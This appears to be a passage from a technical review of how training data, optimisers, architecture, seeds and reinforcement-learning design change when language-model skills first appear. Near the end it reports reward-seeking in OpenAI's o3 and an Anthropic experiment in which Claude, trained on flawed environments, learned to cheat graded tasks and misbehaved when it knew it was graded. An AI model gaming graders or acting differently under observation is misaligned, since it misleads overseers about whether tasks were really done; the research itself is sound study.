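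In the largest test of patterning so far, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score the responses of other models, usually to train them by reinforcement learning, and often favour long or elaborately formatted answers. The researchers reweighted 74,508 pairs of responses, each with one marked as preferred, to try to reduce this bias rather than to target a circuit or an onset.

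Their measurements were the losses on three parts of a benchmark. In the easy part, the better response is also the longer or more formatted one, and in the hard part it is the plainer one. They aimed to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the others. Retraining with the resulting weights raised accuracy on the hard part from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it on the easy part from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 percentage points. These are averages over five random seeds. Because they used the same benchmark for both the target and the main test, the results probably overstate how much the bias would fall elsewhere.

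The method had one large side effect, a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on the easy part of the safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The method had reduced their average weight to 0.27, apparently because the preferred responses were so much longer. Restoring their weights to 1 shrank the drop to 13.3 points without weakening the main effect. Developers can inspect and correct the weights of individual training pairs in this way, which is an advantage over changing the network directly.

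The reweighting was again large. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at this strength the theory gives only a direction for the change. The equation narrowed the search, but they still had to choose the target and strength by trying several combinations and retraining.

Controlling when a circuit first appears poses a more basic difficulty. In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet measured χ on a finished model and used it to weight data for a new run from the first step, before the circuit existed. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of the same data can reverse during training, so weights measured on a finished model may be wrong for the early steps. The method also requires a model that already has the circuit, so a developer can't use it directly to change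 when a skill first appears if no model has shown that skill.

Reusing data weights computed with a smaller model might help. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter reward model worked about as well in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, raising accuracy on the hard part by 16.0 and 13.6 points. In a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Nobody has yet shown that weights chosen to change when a circuit forms transfer in the same way.

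Reuse would also spread out the computation, which is heavy. Training the 3-million-parameter model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each running one text through the network. Computing the weights for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. The researchers sampled 1,200 versions of the model for each of the 16 heads, so each text needed 19,200 passes. For the reward model, the estimates took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

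Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises with the square of model size, while the compute for measuring a fixed set of texts rises only in proportion to model size. On that basis, measurement for a model ten times as large would take 50 times its training compute rather than 500. But larger models also train on more text, so if every training token needs its own weight, the number of measurements grows too and the ratio may not improve. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or reweighting only during critical windows.

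Finally, someone has to choose which structure to target. Wang and Murfet could identify the second pattern in their data as induction because researchers had already studied induction heads in that model. Susceptibilities can sometimes reveal an unfamiliar structure, and researchers used them to discover one in the same model that tracks runs of spaces. Wang and Murfet then weakened that structure by shortening the runs of spaces in the training data. They also produced a similar structure for brackets by adding long runs of closing brackets. In both cases they chose the change to the data by looking at the structure, without solving the patterning equation.

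## Architecture, optimiser settings and random seeds

Developers can also change the optimiser's settings or the network's design instead of the data. The best-studied example of a delay that depends on such settings is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on unseen ones only much later. In small networks, researchers can lengthen, shorten or remove this delay. There is less evidence from language models. Even with identical settings, two runs can differ in whether they learn a skill at all.

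### A delay between memorising and generalising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained on a random part of the table, and had to predict the missing entries.

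In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of the training questions right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other half for 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to get almost all of those questions right. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can begin.

The amount of training data has a large effect on how long a model takes to generalise. In a task about reordering five objects, when the researchers trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data they removed increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples changed much less. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose together.

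*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 can learn a general solution. The transformers represent each number as a rotation and add two numbers by combining their rotations, which works for every pair of numbers.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a race between memorising and finding a general solution. To time memorisation alone, they trained small transformers on random answers, which offer no rule to learn. The number of passes through the data was about

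12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill. Filling half of the capacity takes about 3,100 passes. A network five times as large would fill only a tenth and need about 37.

The time to generalise fell less steeply with network size than the time to memorise. Small networks therefore generalised with no delay, even when they could memorise all the training data. The delay became consistent at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. A developer could remove the delay by choosing a smaller network, but the skill would then tend to appear later.

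### Weight decay and the size of the weights

On one common account, memorising the table takes larger weights (parameter values) than the general solution does, so weight decay, which shrinks them at every step, gradually moves a network from one to the other. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula from this idea. Up to a constant factor,

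delay ≈ (1 / ηλ) × ln(V₁ / V₂)

Here η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. V₁ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised the training set, and V₂ is the same sum after it generalises. V₁ was 7.5 to 28.5 times V₂ in the experiments. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the formula gives about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, and ten times as many with a weight decay of 0.1.

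In their runs, the wait was about 2,100 steps with a weight decay of 1 and 12,700 with 0.1. Networks failed to grok at 0.01 or 5. With too little weight decay, the network is still memorising when the run ends, and too much prevents it from reaching a good solution.

Estimates differ on how strongly weight decay affects the delay before generalisation. In the one-layer transformers of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs and found a weaker relationship, in which a tenfold cut in weight decay makes generalisation take about 4.4 times as long. In those runs, the share of the data used for training had a steeper effect than either weight decay or the learning rate.

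Starting with larger weights also lengthens the delay. If this doubled the size of the weights at the point of memorisation, V₁ would be four times as large, and the delay given by the formula would be about 1,400 steps longer at the settings above. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, started from the idea that networks generalise well only when the size of their weights is within a certain range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

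These results leave open whether the size of the weights itself causes the delay. To test this, Truong, Doan and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). The networks could generalise at any of the sizes tested, but holding the weights 10% larger roughly doubled the time they took to do so. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the optimiser soon undid the change. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, changed the relationship between weight size and delay. Since language models generally use some form of normalisation, this way of controlling the delay may not carry over to them.

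Small weights aren't necessary either. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), penalties on other properties of the weights also led to generalisation, in one case while the overall size of the weights grew.

### Rounding errors and wasted updates

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks trained without weight decay sometimes begin to generalise and then abruptly stop because of rounding errors. A network gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1.

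In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score is about 16 higher than every other score, the other exponentials are too small to change the softmax's total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer produces any update that favours the right answer. The lead needed is about 7 in 16-bit arithmetic and 36 in 64-bit. As expected, networks got further before stopping with a 64-bit softmax, and less far with a 16-bit one.

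The researchers then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks that had only memorised now generalised without any weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. The rounding errors also help explain why Power and colleagues found grokking without weight decay but *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* did not. Smaller training sets are easier to memorise, so the errors begin sooner, sometimes before the network has made any progress on unseen examples.

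The scores grow because a network that already gets every training answer right can still reduce its loss by multiplying all the scores by the same number. That changes none of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorisation mostly did this, by scaling up the existing weights. They removed that part of each update:

g′ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] θ

Here θ is the vector of weights, g is the original gradient, and g′ is the part of g at right angles to θ. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps, without an initial period in which it only memorised. Weight decay counteracts the same growth, but only once the penalty on large weights exceeds the reduction in loss they bring, which would explain why generalisation comes late.

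The delay also depends on how the numbers are represented. It disappeared when Prieto and colleagues gave each number a short random binary code instead of its own separate input, because the training examples became harder to memorise. Together with the results on network size, this suggests that a long delay requires a training set the network can memorise easily.

### Changing the optimiser

Several studies have compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), networks generalised after an average of 103 passes through the data with Muon and 153 with AdamW. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) found that transformers trained with either optimiser fitted the training examples within 800 steps. Generalisation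 then took an average of 12,544 more steps with Muon and 30,100 with AdamW, counting only the settings that succeeded.

The difference was smaller when each optimiser used its selected settings, with medians of 5,400 and 8,300 steps over five seeds. The Muon runs were also unstable after generalising. In one subtraction run, accuracy on unseen examples fell below 95% in 18 later tests, with a low of 1.5%. The matching AdamW run had no such drops.

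Instability can also make onset hard to define. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026), a high learning rate shortened the whole process to about 400 steps, but accuracy with AdamW fell below 90% between 58 and 82 times after first reaching the target. Recording only the first success would overstate how stable the skill was. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) avoids this by requiring five successive tests at 99% accuracy. By that measure, a model trained with a modified Muon generalised after 290 steps on addition modulo 103, compared with 2,320 steps with ordinary Muon. The comparison used one seed, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

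### Whether pretraining has the same delay

Grokking experiments repeat a small training set many times, while a language model usually sees most of its pretraining text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

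They found that the loss on different groups of training text levelled off at different times, and that performance on related test questions improved later, with a longer delay for text that the model took longer to learn. But the researchers had grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which partly accounts for the sharp rise in each group. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

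Muckatira and colleagues instead trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They separated the pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on the unseen phrases reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps later than on the seen ones, depending on the run and the kind of grammar tested.

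Of the 67 kinds of grammar in the full test, six met the criteria, and this lag appeared in five of them. Random divisions of the same sentences didn't produce it. However, phrases that appear in ordinary text are probably also made of more common words, and the random divisions don't rule out word frequency as the cause. The model may also have seen the same grammatical rule in other phrases, so the unseen phrases don't necessarily test a new rule.

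Pretraining therefore seems to include short lags between familiar and unfamiliar examples, but there is no good evidence of a delay like the one in the original arithmetic run, where generalisation took about a thousand times as long as memorisation. Neither study tested whether weight decay or the optimiser, which both affect the lag on arithmetic, also affects it in pretraining.

### Building in part of a circuit

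Architecture can change onset more directly if it supplies a part that the network would otherwise have to learn. The best example is an experiment in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022). When a token attends to earlier positions, it compares its query with a key at each position. In the experiment, each key automatically includes information about the preceding token, which does the job of the previous-token head.

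One-layer models gained in-context learning with these "smeared" keys but not with ordinary keys. Two-layer models with smeared keys gained it earlier than otherwise identical models with ordinary keys.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into three parts and attributes the sudden drop in loss to their interaction. Muşat and colleagues theorise that an untrained first layer weakens the signal for learning to match tokens, so doing that layer's work from the start should remove this obstacle. Adding capacity without supplying a missing part may help much less, which is consistent with the finding that model size makes no detectable difference to when induction heads form.

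Canon layers are a newer, more general form of local mixing. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, adds a small component that combines each token's representation with those of its near neighbours. According to a 2026 continuation, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, they make up 0.15% of the parameters of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.07% at 8 billion. In the first layers they provide the same local step as smeared keys, so attention doesn't have to, but most of the benefit comes from later layers.

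Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers can double a model's reasoning depth on artificial tasks, but this doesn't show whether the model learned anything sooner. Given the results with smeared keys, Canon layers seem likely to help models learn skills that depend on neighbouring tokens earlier. Confirming this would require testing checkpoints of matched models with and without these layers.

Extra depth has less predictable effects. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), depth-2 networks took about 72,000 steps to grok, none of the depth-4 networks grokked, and depth-8 networks took about 33,000 steps. With some seeds, networks never grokked. In the number-sequence experiments, deeper models learned more rules under a curriculum, but this again describes the final result rather than when the models learned the rules. The OLMoE study doesn't compare its mixture-of-experts model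 with an ordinary model trained on the same data, so it can't show whether using experts changes the timing.

### Growing a model during training

Developers can also enlarge a model partway through training. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) added layers while moving to harder text. This improved scores on later tests, while adding layers without changing the data did not. Starting with half of the final number of layers worked best. As in the work on Canon layers, these scores don't show when any particular skill appeared.

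Growing a model during training could make it harder to control when capabilities appear. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes expanding a model with 1.78 billion parameters in stages into a mixture of experts with about 120 billion. The data became harder during training, while some parameters, including the token embeddings, stayed frozen. Shravan reports that sudden changes in the data left the remaining parameters to make the whole adjustment, which risked very large updates. To avoid this, each data mixture was blended gradually into the next.

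The evidence for this problem is very thin. Shravan calls it the weakest-supported failure in the report, gives no measurements, and has no saved record that isolates the instability. There was also no comparison run that made the same data change without freezing anything. Shravan's account is a plausible warning about changing data and architecture together, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how serious it is.

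Shravan also had other problems. An early conversion to the 120-billion-parameter model left some parameters at random values without producing an error. The only sign was a starting loss of about 2.95 instead of 2.55. In the 9-billion-parameter stage, one group of data supplied about 57% of each batch instead of the intended 8% for roughly 23,000 steps, according to records of the training sessions. A developer studying onset could easily mistake the effect of such an error for that of the planned schedule.

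Copying experts can also leave much of the new capacity unused. When Shravan made 460 experts from 20, the router favoured one copy in each group, and within a few hundred steps 168 experts were inactive. Choosing experts partly at random early in training kept them all in use. These figures come from session records of a version that Shravan did not release. The report tracks loss on different kinds of text rather than individual skills, so it has no direct evidence about when a model gains each skill.

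### Why identical settings can give different results

Random seeds limit all of these methods. A seed often sets the order of the data as well as the initial parameters. In addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, networks of the same size learned the task with some seeds and failed with others. Successful runs first appeared suddenly, once the network had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most runs still failed until the networks were larger. The smallest network that can learn a skill may therefore be much smaller than the one in which a developer first sees it.

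The share of successful runs then rose gradually, which can look like a jump when there is only one run at each size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. The average over many runs would rise steadily, but a researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would often move the jump to a different size.

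The data mixture and model size can make the result more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues retrained partly reset language models on a mixture with 10% exam questions, the 80 runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that answered in the multiple-choice format and a group that failed to. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored about as well as guessing or better. In the grammar experiment, however, some runs learned the word-order rule even when every sentence that distinguished the two rules favoured the grammatical one.

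The ordinary training loss doesn't show which group a run belongs to. Across the 80 seeds, the losses formed a single smooth cluster, while performance on the exam questions was clearly divided. A developer also can't find a lucky seed with a small model and reuse it for a large one, because the same seed produces unrelated initial parameters in models of different sizes.

Broad measures of training can be stable across random seeds even when the onset of a particular skill varies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training followed a very similar course across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outliers. But in Pythia models of the same sizes, Baherwani and colleagues found large differences in when individual runs learned to continue a repeated string.

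This makes single runs weak evidence about a training setting. Suppose a change raises the chance of learning a skill from 30% to 50%. If a researcher trains one model with each setting, the better setting will look better 35% of the time, worse 15% of the time, and the same the other half of the time. Testing for the absence of a skill has a similar problem. If 30% of runs would learn the skill, three runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and even ten runs will about 3% of the time.

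## Timing the appearance of skills in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, however badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs with automatic tests, the model learns only from its own attempts and may learn nothing if they all fail. The resulting plateau is easier to explain than the ones in pretraining. Developers can partly predict whether a run will get past it, and can shorten it by giving partial credit or changing what the model practises.

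### Why failure teaches nothing

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The optimiser makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in 16 is correct, the average reward is 0.0625. The correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.9375, and each of the others has −0.0625. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

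| Success rate per attempt | Groups that all fail | Groups that all succeed | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 99% | 0% | 85% | 15% |

Even when some attempts succeed, a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows an equation from population genetics to predict this:

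dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The behaviour's reward advantage, g, is measured in standard deviations within a group, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If g stays fixed, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%, and a behaviour that starts in 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. Nearly 90% of the wait from 1% to 50% comes before the behaviour reaches 10%, so a graph of its progress looks flat and then steep. The report fitted the constant to a single run and applied the equation to behaviours relevant to alignment, so it doesn't test how well the equation works for very rare skills.

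### Counting the successes a run needs

The equation describes average progress, but luck matters a lot when successes are few. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs. They trained small transformers, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million simple text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In about one game in 20, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed key looks the same in both cases, but after two failures the hammer is more likely to work.

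The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for escaping the room in time. When the switch appeared in one of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in one of 232 or more rarely, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer in those runs, because it kept rewarding the model for using the key.

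Results were usually all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine pairs of obstacles and tools, and 53 learned to switch for all nine. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by using the model from before reinforcement learning to calculate how many groups of attempts should contain at least one that switched and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when the calculation gave about 10 such groups, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80.

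With the switch in one of 232 decisions, the researchers also gave 20 runs four or eight times as many attempts. The count predicted that about 15 of these runs would learn the switch, and 15 did. A developer who saw only the original 90 failures could have concluded that the model could not learn it.

For a fixed number of attempts, larger groups can make success less likely. With groups of 256, 102,400 attempts covered only 400 problems, and one run in ten learned the switch, compared with nine in ten for groups of 4 or 16. If one problem in 20 has a changed lock, 400 problems include about 20 in which using the hammer can win, too few to reach 35 successful groups.

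Repeating problems made runs more likely to succeed. With the same number of groups, six of ten runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 times. Restarting made success less likely because each restart discarded the progress made so far. Nine of ten runs succeeded with an uninterrupted budget, but splitting the budget into eight fresh starts produced at least one success in only three of ten cases.

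The threshold of 35 applies to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, raised it two- to threefold. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers couldn't test the count on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model because it didn't play whole games reliably. The general method should be more useful than the number. Before a run, a developer can estimate how often the model succeeds at a skill and work out how many useful groups the budget will provide.

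### Partial credit

This approach doesn't help if the model never succeeds, since the expected count is then zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied such a case using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the puzzle family they studied most, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

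The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters. It didn't solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it on 742 puzzles and compared three kinds of reward. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a standstill after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
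| Share of tests passed, then all or nothing | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the change, then a jump to nearly 100% |

Partial credit gives a signal even when every attempt fails, as long as some attempts pass more tests than others. But it also rewards programs that pass the easy tests and would never pass them all, which may be why it stopped helping. Used briefly, it made complete solutions just common enough for the model to learn from the stricter reward. Sun and colleagues call the later jump grokking, but this model was still failing on its training examples just before the jump, unlike the networks in the arithmetic experiments.

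Two methods shortened the 450 steps before the jump. The first was to save successful attempts and add up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. With this method, performance rose more slowly after the jump, probably because the saved attempts came from an older version of the model. The second was to show the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, but this made training less stable.

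Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Partial credit also requires a way to grade incomplete work, which is easy for programs with many tests but harder for a mathematical proof.

### Easier problems first

Sun and colleagues also tested whether easier puzzles could replace partial credit. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target family. In one intermediate family, programs had to recognise patterns of colours, and the model went on to solve nearly all of the target puzzles. In the other, programs had to read the colours as binary numbers and compare them with a threshold, and the model made little progress on the target. As with the curricula for artificial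 tasks, success depended on whether the early problems taught a part of the later skill.

Another option is to keep the task the same and simplify what the model can do. In *Mix & Match*, Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play in a three-dimensional game world with 756 possible actions. With so many actions, random exploration rarely finds a good sequence. They therefore mixed the agent's choices with those of a simpler agent limited to nine actions, trained the full agent to imitate the simpler one, and shifted control to the full agent as training went on. The full agent learned faster than one trained with all 756 actions from the start and ended with a higher score, on average over three runs. An agent with only the nine actions also learned fast but had a lower final score.

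### Worked examples and problems of middling difficulty

A model can also learn from worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so that some of its attempts succeed from the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models pretrained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. For the same total compute, midtraining on worked problems followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

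Very little earlier exposure to a context may be enough for reinforcement learning to teach longer problems in it. Another experiment varied how often pretraining included simple two-operation problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve longer problems in that context, even ones with 20 operations, when the simple problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%.

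Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had practised, consistently extended its abilities to harder problems. Problems with 7 to 10 operations made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while problems with 17 to 20 were mostly too hard for it to solve. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and retesting the pool as the model improves so that problems that were too hard can be added when they become useful.

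A simple calculation supports this advice. Nearly every group of 16 attempts gives a training signal when the success rate is 50%, compared with 15% of groups when it is 1% or 99%. Replacing problems the model solves 1% of the time with ones it solves 10% of the time gives more than five times as many useful groups for the same computation. But this speeds up learning of the harder skill only if practice on the easier problems carries over to it.

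These experiments are weaker evidence about timing than the experiments with partial credit, because Zhang and colleagues compared the models' final abilities rather than the step at which each ability appeared. The results show that worked examples and a good choice of problems can determine whether a model gains a skill within a given budget, but they don't show how much sooner the model gains it.

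### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@128 of 72%. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, users will see a large improvement, even though the original model could usually have solved the problem within 128 attempts.

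Sun and colleagues summarise the sceptical case made by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform the original models when given one attempt, but that the originals match or outperform them when given many attempts. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning shifts probability among solutions the model already contains. It finds that the useful changes affect only a small number of tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain.

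The Manufactoria result is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills, since the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving the whole family of puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for both views in one set of experiments. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems within the range of pretraining. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were well chosen. The sceptics' results came mostly from mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well, so the findings may not conflict.

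It also depends on what counts as new. If the original Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%, but not necessarily zero. At 0.02%, the 768 attempts in each training step would still produce a success about every six or seven steps. A long training run can therefore reinforce a solution that is too rare for any practical test to find.

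*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* suggests a middle position, that models improve by combining familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. In another experiment that fits this view, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate examples for complications such as gravity or a moving box. Performance jumped at about step 200. Before then, the model almost never handled combinations it hadn't practised, such as gravity with a moving box, but afterwards it did so 60% to 70% of the time. It still failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that the ball's path repeats perfectly.

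How well developers can predict when a skill will appear depends partly on whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or only makes existing ones reliable. If it only makes them reliable, the skill first appears in pretraining, and developers can look for it by sampling many attempts before reinforcement learning starts. Progress during reinforcement learning may also be fairly regular. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and found that one pattern of parameter change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and grew almost linearly. Extrapolating this pattern from early in the run sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the performance.

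If reinforcement learning can create skills, or make extremely rare ones common, tests of the original model will miss some of them. A test of the Manufactoria model 400 steps after the change of reward would have found under 1% of programs correct, yet soon afterwards nearly all were. Extrapolating from the early part of that run probably could not have predicted the jump. A developer would have to keep testing throughout training, and would learn more from the share of individual tests passed, or the number of groups with a success, than from the overall score.

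### What a varied set of environments favours

Developers usually train on many environments at once, each a kind of task with its own automatic grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during such training. The aim is to find out which pressures encourage misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

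*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a related calculation with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with success. Suppose 20% of attempts show some trait, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, so the trait spreads even if the reward doesn't target it. If only 1% of attempts show the trait, the covariance is about 0.002, and if none do, it is zero and the trait can't spread. The covariance is also zero when every attempt fails, so a skill can't spread then either.

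Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. To see why, suppose a run has 100,000 attempts, and the model uses a trick specific to the current environment in 1% of them and a general strategy in 0.1%. With ten environments, the model tries each trick and the general strategy 100 times. With 1,000 environments, it tries each trick only once but still tries the general strategy 100 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion and finds that, with enough variety, a general strategy can win even if it is very rare at the start.

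A skill that many environments share, such as checking an answer before giving it, should appear sooner in a varied mixture, because success in any of those environments reinforces it. In the key-and-hammer game, one run learned to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative, because it had learned to switch on the other obstacles. If adding environments leaves too few successes for a skill that only one environment needs, that skill should appear later or not at all. To avoid this, a developer could increase the total budget along with the number of environments, or train on the specialised environment separately for a while.

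The prediction also covers general strategies that the developer may not want, such as reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what the grader will reward instead of doing the task as intended. This can increase reward in almost any graded environment. Apollo and OpenAI reported signs of it in OpenAI's o3, where versions with more reinforcement learning were more inclined to do what the grader would reward when that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The effect may depend on the model or its training, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

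Flawed environments are a particular problem because cheating can work in many of them. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks in general, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It also misbehaved on the alignment tests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Training on varied environments may therefore teach a model to cheat as readily as it teaches a useful skill, so a developer who adds environments to a mixture needs to check that each one rewards the intended solution.

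## Proposals to smooth, delay or withhold capabilities for safety

Most of the methods so far aim to make a skill appear sooner or at lower cost, whereas safety proposals aim to smooth, delay or prevent its appearance. The main proposal for making skills appear gradually is a new loss function, which nobody seems to have tried. There is far more evidence on withholding knowledge, because researchers have removed whole subjects from training data and measured how easily later training brings them back. The newest proposal came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers delay capabilities together by agreeing not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor them better.

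### Weighting the loss towards the weakest skill

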